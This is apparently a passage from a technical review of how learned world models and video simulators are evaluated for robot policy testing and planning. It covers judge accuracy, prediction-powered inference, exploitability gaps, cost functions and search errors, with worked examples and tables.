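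The team then used an image editor to change the starting images and rebuilt the edited scenes in the real world as closely as they could. For the strongest policy, the simulator predicted that extra toys on the table would hurt performance least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar target object most. Results from real trials agreed, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06 over four kinds of change. Since the MMRV is above zero, at least one pair of conditions was out of order or tied in the simulator. The videos also showed why the policy failed with unfamiliar objects. For example, the robot reached for a banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

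The team ran more than 1,600 real trials in total. They searched for unsafe behaviour in the simulator first, so they never had to put anyone at risk to look for it. They generated scenes with a hazard that neither the picture nor the instruction revealed on its own. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it followed an instruction to close a laptop while a pair of scissors was still lying on it. When the team recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

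These trials confirm that the simulator can find real faults, but the team reports only examples, not how often predicted hazards failed to appear in reality or how many real hazards the simulator missed. Missed hazards matter more for safety, because a policy that behaves safely in the simulator may still be dangerous. They are a serious possibility because the simulator is weakest at contact with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

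### Who decides that an imagined robot succeeded

A generated video doesn't come with a score, so a person or a vision-language model has to judge whether the robot succeeded. For PiL-World, three people judged each run. Wang and colleagues used a vision-language model for their four tasks and people for a second, harder set. WorldGym, a video model for testing robot policies, uses GPT-4o as the judge. The first paper on WorldGym, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), tested GPT-4o on videos with known outcomes. GPT-4o recognised 81% of the successes in real robot videos and rarely marked a failure as a success.

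If a judge passes a share $t$ of true successes and a share $f$ of failures, and a share $p$ of the imagined runs really do show success, the reported success rate is

$$\hat R = f + (t-f)\,p$$

With $t = 0.81$ and, for example, $f = 0.05$, a policy that succeeds in 80% of imagined runs gets 66%, and one that succeeds in 10% gets 13%. The formula is linear and increasing, so it preserves the order of the policies and the Pearson correlation.

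This makes the judge's errors hard to separate from the model's. A perfect video model with a judge that passed 10.5% of failures and rejected 7.5% of successes would also produce ProWorld's line of $0.82x + 10.53$. The change in the line after adding failure data is better evidence about the model, as long as the judge stayed the same.

A judge whose accuracy varies between tasks or policies can also change how the policies rank. When GPT-4o saw only the first and last frames of the test videos, its accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% across four groups of tasks. WorldGym also instructs GPT-4o to disregard objects' identities when necessary, because the videos have low resolution. Putting any object in the basket can then count as a success, even if the policy picks up the banana when the task is to pick up the brush.

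Asking the judge several times reduces only its random mistakes. *World-Gymnast* (2026) takes a majority of five verdicts on each video. If each verdict is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time, but voting doesn't help when the judge misreads a video the same way every time. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) replaces GPT-4o with the newer Claude Opus 5.5, but still shows it only frames 0, 20 and 40. Even a judge that read those frames perfectly could miss an object that vanished and returned between them.

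Another approach gives the judge a written rubric intended to keep the video model's errors from affecting its verdict. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* uses such a rubric and reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard for eight policies. Because the video model and its training method are also new, the result doesn't show how much the rubric contributed.

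### Correcting many imagined trials with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. Let $f(X)$ be the judged outcome of an imagined run from scene $X$, and $Y$ the outcome of a real run from the same scene. With $n$ scenes run both ways and $N$ further scenes run only in the model, the estimated real success rate is

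$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X'_j)}_{\text{imagined trials}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)}_{\text{correction}}$$

If both sets of scenes are random samples from the same source, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the model and the judge are. Its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(f)/N + \mathrm{Var}(Y-f)/n$.

Suppose an evaluator runs a policy on 50 scenes, once in reality and once in the model. The policy succeeds both times in 27 scenes, fails both times in 15, succeeds only in the model in 7, and succeeds only in reality in 1. Its success rate is 56% in reality and 68% in the model, so the correction is −12 points. If 1,000 further imagined trials give a 70% success rate, the corrected estimate is 58%. The standard error of this estimate is 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the 50 real trials alone, so it is about as precise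 as an estimate from 79 real trials. A million imagined trials would reduce the error only to 5.4 points, because the correction is still estimated from 50 scenes.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this on a real robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used a physics simulator instead of a learned model, but the estimator works the same way for both. For one policy, they paired real and simulated trials on 60 objects and added simulated trials on up to 700 more. The 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach the same precision for this policy, and over 20% fewer for a second policy.

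The method gave no benefit when the second policy started only from its three easier positions. The correlation between paired real and simulated scores was then about −0.05, and the differences within pairs varied more than the real scores did. This correlation is measured across individual trials, where a high value is harder to achieve than across the average scores of policies. A model that predicted every policy's success rate exactly could still be wrong about which trials succeed. It would then rank policies well but do little to reduce the number of real trials needed.

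### Policies unlike the tested ones

Agreement for one policy is weak evidence of agreement for a policy that visits different states, and Quevedo and colleagues' experiments show how much this can matter. They ran a robot policy called OpenVLA in WorldGym and in LIBERO, a hand-written simulator that stood in for reality. Some of WorldGym's training data came from OpenVLA. They then tested copies of the policy with random noise added to the actions, which took the robot away from familiar behaviour.

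| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in WorldGym |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four task groups | 67% | 42% |
| With a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues report that WorldGym preserved the ranking of the policies. This is true of the three noisy copies, but when the original policy is included, a copy that almost always fails in LIBERO ranks first in WorldGym, and the MMRV is 0.29. That copy's 50% success rate in WorldGym has a standard error of 15 points, so it and the original policy may succeed about equally often there, but their success rates in LIBERO are 58 points apart.

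*WorldGym*, a later version of the work by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, compares the model with real robots. It reports a high correlation for a set of established robot policies, and correct rankings across policy versions, sizes and stages of training. The Veo-based evaluation also compared versions of one policy, and PiL-World's correlation came from training stages of a single policy. Such policies probably visit similar states. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states.

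Correcting estimates with real trials doesn't remove this limit, because each correction applies only to the policy tested. Real trials of OpenVLA would show that WorldGym underrates it by about 24 points. Adding 24 points to the estimate for the slightly noisy copy would raise it from 50% to 74%, when the copy's true rate is 9%. Each new policy therefore needs some real trials of its own. This matters most for a policy optimised against the model, because the optimisation favours actions whose results the model overrates.

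## Planning with the model and exploiting its errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, even if that value is high only because of an error in the model. The usual test is planning success, the share of episodes in which the planner reaches the goal in the real environment. This is the most direct evidence that a model is useful, but it combines the effects of the model, the search and how the planner scores predicted outcomes. Regret and the exploitability gap help separate these effects.

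### Regret and the exploitability gap

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy or plan $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value in the model. If the planner chooses $\hat\pi$ and the best available choice is $\pi^*$, then

$$\text{regret} = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi), \qquad \text{exploitability gap} = \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$$

Regret is the true value lost by the choice, and the exploitability gap is the amount by which the model overrates it. Suppose there are three plans:

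| | True value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 8 |
| Plan B | 4 | 9 |
| Plan C | 2 | 3 |

The planner chooses B, with a regret of 6 and a gap of 5. Either number can be zero while the other is large. If the model rated every plan 100 too high, the planner would choose A, with no regret and a gap of 100. If the model rated A at 3 and the other plans correctly, the planner would choose B, with a regret of 6 and no gap. B would then perform exactly as predicted, so running it would not reveal that a better plan existed.

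Adding and subtracting the predicted values splits regret into three parts:

$$\text{regret} = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{best plan underrated}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{exploitability gap}}$$

In the table, these are 2, −1 and 5. The middle part can't be positive if the search found the plan with the model's highest rating. It is positive when the search missed the best plan even though that plan had a higher model rating than the chosen one.

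Yu and colleagues define both quantities this way and also define policy lift, the true gain over a baseline policy. Regret is harder to measure than the other two because it requires the value of the best plan, which evaluators seldom know. They can instead use the value of a strong reference policy or of the best plan on a fixed list.

### Why a search finds flattering errors

Suppose every plan has a true value of 0 and the model's errors in predicting these values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The predictions are correct on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and the average of that highest prediction rises with the number of candidates.

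| Plans compared | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value of the best-looking plan | 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| True value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exploitability gap comes entirely from the selection. It does no harm here, because all the plans are equally good. But if we add a familiar plan that is worth 1 and that the model values correctly, a more thorough search leads to a worse decision. The planner picks the familiar plan 84% of the time when there is one untried plan, 18% of the time when there are ten, and almost never when there are 100.

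Planning with a faulty model can still be worthwhile when plans differ in value. If the true values of 1,000 plans also follow a standard normal distribution, the chosen plan has an average predicted value of 4.58 and an average true value of 2.29, while the best plan averages 3.24. The prediction is twice the true value, but the planner still obtains 71% of the best possible value, compared with 0 for a random choice.

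Errors are usually larger for unfamiliar plans, which makes selection more harmful. Suppose all plans are again worth 0, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 900 familiar plans and 1 for 100 unfamiliar ones. The average squared error is only 0.109, but the winner is almost certain to be unfamiliar. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares this effect to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an image classifier. The cross-entropy method can strengthen the effect because each round draws new candidates close to the previous winners.

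An error that all candidates share has no such effect, because adding the same amount to every plan's value doesn't change which plan ranks first. Partly shared errors have a smaller effect than independent ones. If the errors of 1,000 equally good plans have a correlation of 0.99, the best-looking plan appears only 0.32 better than the average plan, compared with 3.24 if the errors are independent. Similar plans pass through similar states and tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 candidates usually provide far fewer than 1,000 independent chances of an overestimate.

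### A learned game without fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration in *World Models*, which predates the survey of the same name. They trained an agent entirely inside a learned version of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the game.

"World Models" recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained an encoder to compress each frame to 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict a distribution over the next latent state and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then tuned a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible in the game simulated by the second network.

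Temperature controls how random the samples from the predicted distribution are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game | Exploitability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
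| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned game never fire, whatever the agent does. The controller scored almost perfectly there, but in the real game it scored slightly below random play's 210. In an earlier experiment, an agent found ways of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber think such tricks were easier to find because the controller could read the prediction network's internal state, which no player of the real game can see.

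A higher temperature makes the learned game harder and its faults harder to exploit reliably, but too much randomness makes it difficult to learn anything. The gap between scores in the learned game and the real one is closest to zero at 1.30, but the best real score comes at 1.15, so a small gap doesn't identify the best policy. Scores in the learned game don't identify it either, because they fall steadily as the temperature rises.

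Newer models can also have large gaps between predicted and real scores. DIAMOND is an agent that learns inside a model that generates Atari frames. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) compares the agent's predicted and real scores on Pong, where the final margin ranges from −21 to 21. Across six settings with 48 runs each, the average gap ranged from 0.6 to 23.9 points, and the model never underestimated the score.

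### Likelihood and reward across 3,400 models

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether models with a higher one-step likelihood also gave better control. They used 1,000 models of a cart-pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They controlled the simulator with a cross-entropy planner using each model, averaged the reward over ten trials, and correlated that average with the model's log-likelihood on three kinds of data.

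| Test data | Cart-pole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Data collected while learning | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Likelihood and reward were positively correlated in five of the six cases, but never strongly. The correlation was weak when the test data covered the whole state space, most of which the controller never visits. The low correlation for the half-cheetah on expert data may have another cause, since some early trials ended in a failure the runner couldn't recover from, and the rewards split into two groups.

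Lambert and colleagues argue that the correlation between likelihood and reward would be perfect if the usual assumptions held. This standard is too strict because once a model is good enough to earn close to the maximum reward, further gains in likelihood can't raise the reward much. That lowers the correlation even if likelihood ranks the models correctly.

Their other experiment avoids this problem. They took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward, while heavily penalizing any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood slightly improved. The last layer contains about 1% of the model's parameters, and the planned actions looked similar before and after the change except for one peak. High likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee good control. The experiment doesn't measure how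 often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers searched for one.

Giving more weight to training transitions near an expert's path helped when data were scarce, but this requires knowing a good path in advance. Training only on points very close to the path made control worse, apparently because the model was unreliable whenever the controller strayed from that path.

Large differences in prediction error can also not matter for planning. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reports an 8.15-fold difference in squared error with no detectable difference in planning. Two of its model designs performed equally well, within a preset margin, under each of four planners. In an example from *VPFlow*, a model trained to predict values had a larger latent error over 16 steps than one trained to predict states. However, the value-trained model usually had a smaller value error,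 and its agent reached the goal.

### Near goals and far goals

In one task from Singh's August 2026 reproduction of LeWorldModel, planning worked best with the least accurate model. The task has two rooms joined by a door, and a point agent must get within 16 units of a goal position. The planner compares 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and looks 25 environment steps ahead. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the encoded goal image.

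Singh compared three sets of trained weights on the same 50 episodes: those from an early version of the reproduction, those released by LeWorldModel's developers, and those from a corrected version of the reproduction. A near goal is a position the recorded agent reached 25 steps later, and a far goal is one it reached 100 steps later. The one-step error is relative to the error of predicting that nothing changes.

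| Model | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released weights | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

On near goals, success rose as the error fell. On far goals, the early version of the model, which had the largest error, did best by a wide margin. With 50 steps allowed, it left the agent an average of 41 units from the goal. The two more accurate models left the agent 117 to 123 units away, farther than random actions did (111 units). Allowing 150 steps raised the early version's success rate by 26 percentage points, but raised the other two models' rates by only 2 and 6 points. With the early version, the agent had often run out of time, while with the other two it tended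 to overshoot.

The evidence that the early version outperforms the corrected one on far goals is stronger than the evidence that accuracy helps on near goals. With 50 steps allowed for far goals, the early version succeeded in 18 episodes where the corrected version failed, and the opposite happened in one. On near goals, the corrected version's lead over each of the other two could be due to chance.

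The choice of goals had an even larger effect than the choice of model. On the same 50 episodes, the released weights reached 84% of the near goals but only 8% of the targets that the data-collecting policy had been trying to reach, even with three times as many steps. These targets were about 136 units away on average, compared with 46 for the near goals. LeWorldModel's paper specifies far goals and 150 steps, which gives 14%, while its published configuration file specifies near goals and 50 steps, which gives 84%. Only the second result agrees with the paper's reported figure of about 87%.

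The far goals are also an unusual sample. No recording lasts longer than 101 frames, so a far goal can come only from an episode that ran to the limit, and the data-collecting policy had reached its own target in 1.5% of those episodes. The goals are reachable, though, since a controller that knew the true positions reached all 220 far goals it was given in a related test.

### A fault in the measuring

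Singh's reproduction also contained a normalisation fault that made good predictions look bad. The network's batch normalisation layer rescales internal values by their spread, using the current batch of data during training and a stored average from earlier batches during testing. In the corrected version, the stored spread was so small that slightly outdated stored values caused large errors. On the same held-out data, the loss was 4.60 in testing mode and 0.015 in training mode. Recomputing the stored values, without changing any trained weight, reduced the testing loss to 0.0086.

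In three of the four training runs, the faulty loss made it look as if training had failed. It could also have led someone to save the wrong version of a model, because the loss was lowest when the stored values were most up to date, not necessarily when the model was best. Singh repaired all the reproduction's models before the comparison above, and the released weights didn't have the fault.

Planning results were also fragile. Recomputing the stored values of a model that was already sound changed its held-out loss by less than 2%, but changed the outcome of seven of 50 planning episodes. In another experiment, a model reached 79% of far goals in the same room and 40% of equally distant goals in the other room, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The corrected version showed no such difference.

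Each version of the model had only one training run, and each success rate comes from 50 episodes, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The early version also received one past frame as input, while the other two received three, so the reversal on far goals might come from the length of the input instead of the accuracy. Still, the comparison shows that picking the model with the lowest one-step error would have been a poor choice for far goals on this task.

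### The cost function as the cause

Planning success can be a poor test of a transition model because it also depends on the planner, its cost function and its horizon. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, a follow-up by Singh (2026), describes a case where the model was accurate well beyond the planner's horizon but the cost function was flawed. The planner looked 25 steps ahead, and even after 75 steps the corrected model's rollouts had only 19% of the error of a frozen world. The cost was the latent distance to the goal, which rose with true distance only up to about 80 units, then levelled off, and fell slightly beyond about 120. A planner that starts far from the goal can therefore lower its cost by moving farther away.

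Singh left the model unchanged and tried two new costs. The first decodes the agent's position from the latent state and measures its distance to the goal. The second is a small network that estimates how many steps apart two states are. The table shows success on far goals with 150 steps allowed.

| Cost function | Corrected version | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 26% | 14% |
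| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Estimated number of steps | 98% | 34% |

The estimated number of steps did best with the corrected version, even though it tracked straight-line distance less closely than the decoded positions did. At the same straight-line distance, the estimate was 24% higher for pairs of states on opposite sides of the wall than for pairs on the same side. To get from one side to the other, the agent has to go round through the door, even when the two states are close in space.

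The same change of cost function helped less with the released weights, which were less accurate. The small network had been trained on encodings of real images, but a planner applies it to predicted latent states. Applying it to predicted states increased its error by 3% with the corrected version and by 74% with the released weights. Retraining the network on predicted states reduced the 74% increase to 11%, and the 34% in the table was measured after this retraining. The transition model's accuracy therefore mattered again once the cost function was sound.

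Singh concludes that the conflict between prediction and planning disappears under a good cost function, because the most accurate model becomes the best long-distance planner. The test is incomplete because Singh never tried a new cost function on the early version, which reached 80% with the old one. The claim that the cost function caused the failures has better support. Across all four models, the better a model's latent distances ranked true distances, the more often it reached far goals. This match would occur by chance only 1 time in 24, and changing the cost function alone then produced the predicted improvement.

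This kind of failure may not show up as an exploitability gap. If we measure value by latent distance in both the model and reality, the plan may reach almost exactly the latent distance the model predicted while the agent is still at the wrong end of the arena. We can detect the failure from the gap only if we measure the real outcome by what we want, here the agent's actual distance to the goal.

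### Failures of the search

The search can also fail. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines search error as the share of failures that another planner could avoid with the same model, cost function and number of rollouts. Testing one better planner gives a lower bound on that share.

Yin and colleagues studied three published models on three tasks. Two of the models read actions in blocks of five, and in the block-pushing data most of the variation in the actions was between blocks rather than within them. But the standard planner draws all five actions independently, so they largely cancel out. If each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.45, about half that of the training data. So the planner seldom tries a sustained push in one direction. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per block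 and repeated it.

Changing only the search reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes and raised success in all nine combinations of model and task. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore search errors, or 38% at the lower end of the confidence interval. The new search removed 18 failures each for DINO-WM and DDP-WM, while the two models differed by only eight failures. A small difference in success between two models may therefore be weak evidence of which has the better dynamics.

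The 55% figure doesn't rule out model errors, however, because under this definition a failure caused by an overrated plan also counts as a search error if another planner would have avoided that plan. One planner in the study executes a single sampled plan instead of an average. Repeating actions reduced its success at block pushing, and 35% of the movements in its plans were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for the cross-entropy method. A search that stays on familiar actions, as MuZero's does with its policy prior, can hide model errors that a less restricted search would exploit.

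### The same candidates for every model

One way to take the search out of the comparison is to give the model a fixed list of plans. Zhu, Li and Zhu, in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, drew 300 action sequences for each starting state and ran them all in the simulator. They then compared the 30 sequences that the model ranked best with the 30 that really ended closest to the goal:

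$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{\bar d(\text{model's 30}) - \bar d(\text{best 30})}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average real distance to the goal, and $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest distances among all 300 sequences. If the sequences end between 10 and 110 units from the goal, and the best 30 average 20 units while the model's 30 average 35, the regret is 0.15.

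They also compared the model's single top choice with the single best sequence. Starting states with similar one-step errors could have very different regret, so one-step error is a poor guide to where a model's choices will be bad. This comparison is between starting states for the same model, so it doesn't rank different models.

To learn which errors matter, Zhu and colleagues altered trained LeWorldModel networks without retraining them. They split each network's response to actions into a part that one linear formula could describe and a remainder, then rescaled the differences between candidate actions that came from the remainder. Removing those differences raised regret and lowered success in all nine set-ups. However, regret on the first 300 candidates only partly predicts success. On a task with a two-jointed arm, halving the differences raised regret, but in one of the two groups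 of models it also raised average success.

They also compared success rates after making the five-step errors nearly equal by adding a constant offset to the more accurate version's final predictions. On the arm task, a network with its normal response to actions succeeded in 88% of episodes, compared with 74% for a version with an exaggerated response. On a cube-moving task, the normal network succeeded in 68%, compared with 80% for a version with a weakened response. These figures come from one set of trained weights and 50 episodes per task, so the differences are only seven and six episodes.

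The offsets also test the idea that shared errors are harmless. Zhu and colleagues report results for the normal network before and after adding the largest offset.

| Task | Squared error before | Squared error after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 141.6 | 219.4 | 90% | 90% |
| Block pushing | 10.8 | 15.5 | 96% | 94% |
| Two-jointed arm | 49.0 | 73.5 | 82% | 88% |
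| Moving a cube | 72.3 | 81.3 | 72% | 72% |

The error rose by 12–55%, but success barely changed on three tasks and rose on the fourth. A shared offset in the predicted states has the same effect as moving the goal slightly, so it doesn't add exactly the same error to every score, but it did little harm here.

Differences between models can also be large enough to persist across planners. In the same paper, training with an extra penalty for curved latent paths raised success in the two-room task from 90% to 99%, but a strong penalty lowered success in block pushing from 95% to 21%. The main trends were similar under five planners, two of which follow gradients instead of sampling. The choice of planner is therefore a good reason to distrust a lead of a few percentage points, but it can't explain a collapse under every planner.

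### An eight-level ladder

In their June 2026 survey, Yu and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence that a model is useful for decision-making, from the weakest to the most direct.

| Level | What the evidence tests |
|---|---|
| L0 | Whether the images look real |
| L1 | Whether predictions match held-out recordings |
| L2 | Whether the rollout fits the instruction and the scene |
| L3 | Whether it obeys physics and geometry |
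| L4 | Whether changing the action causes the right change |
| L5 | Whether predicted rewards, values or successes are accurate |
| L6 | Whether the model ranks fixed policies correctly |
| L7 | Whether using the model improves real decisions |

They warn that the ladder combines several scales and that a model can meet a higher level without meeting every lower one. A model that predicts only latent states may have no images to judge at L0 and still plan well. L7 is the most direct evidence, but a success rate at that level also depends on the reward model, the optimiser and the data, so they recommend reporting L4 to L6 alongside it. They also recommend never letting good images make up for failure at those levels, because visual scores are an unreliable sign of task success.

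The survey covers roughly forty works that use models to train or evaluate policies, choose actions or produce training data. Most report image error at L1 or final success at L7, and many report nothing else about the model. About a dozen test how well the model ranks fixed policies. Yu and colleagues found essentially none that measures an exploitability gap, even though researchers have long known that optimisers exploit model errors. This count is based on the measures listed in their tables, not on a full check of every appendix. The Pong comparison appeared after the survey, but the 2018 fireball paper had already reported both scores needed to calculate the gap.

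Even at L7, the result depends on how the model is tested. In Singh's tests, the same released weights scored 84% or 8% depending on the goals, and 14% or 70% on far goals depending on the cost function. A claim at this level means little unless it specifies the goals, the planner, the cost function and the number of steps allowed.

### Controls that separate the causes

The most informative control is to run the same planner with the true simulator in place of the learned model, as Hafner and colleagues did for PlaNet, keeping the search settings, objective and starting states the same. If the planner also fails with the simulator, the learned transitions aren't the main problem. For the two-room task, this would mean running every candidate plan in the real environment, encoding its last image and scoring it by latent distance. Latent distance levels off, which suggests that far goals would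 often fail in this test too. The simulator's score isn't a strict upper limit, since a model's errors can occasionally lead a limited planner to a better plan.

Using a fixed set of candidate plans removes the search from the comparison and makes regret easy to calculate, but it requires many simulator runs. Testing 300 candidates from each of 50 starting states takes 15,000 runs. Fixed candidates also miss some exploitation of model errors, because a list drawn at random may contain few of the plans that the model badly overrates, while a search looks for the highest predicted values. Evaluators can also run the plans that each model's own planner selects.

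Varying the number of candidate plans directly tests whether the planner exploits the model's errors. As the number grows, the predicted and true values of the chosen plan should rise together. If the predicted value keeps rising while the true value stalls or falls, the search is selecting plans whose value the model overestimates. Measuring the overestimate for plans chosen without the model helps show how much of it comes from selection. If the model overestimates random plans by 2 and the planner's choices by 5, then 2 comes from general overestimation and the other 3 from selection.

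Tests at several horizons need to distinguish how far ahead the planner looks, how far away the goal is, and how many steps the agent may take. Singh's planner looked 25 steps ahead for both near and far goals, so the drop in success on far goals doesn't show that longer rollouts failed. Tests should also use the same episodes for every model, because paired results can reveal differences that would remain uncertain from separate success rates over 50 episodes.

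Most of these controls are impractical on a real robot. Yu and colleagues suggest, at a minimum, executing the plans that the model rates highest, after removing any that might be unsafe, and reporting how many succeed. A few trials can't measure the gap precisely, but if the model predicts success for ten plans and eight fail, its predictions are clearly not safe to optimise against.
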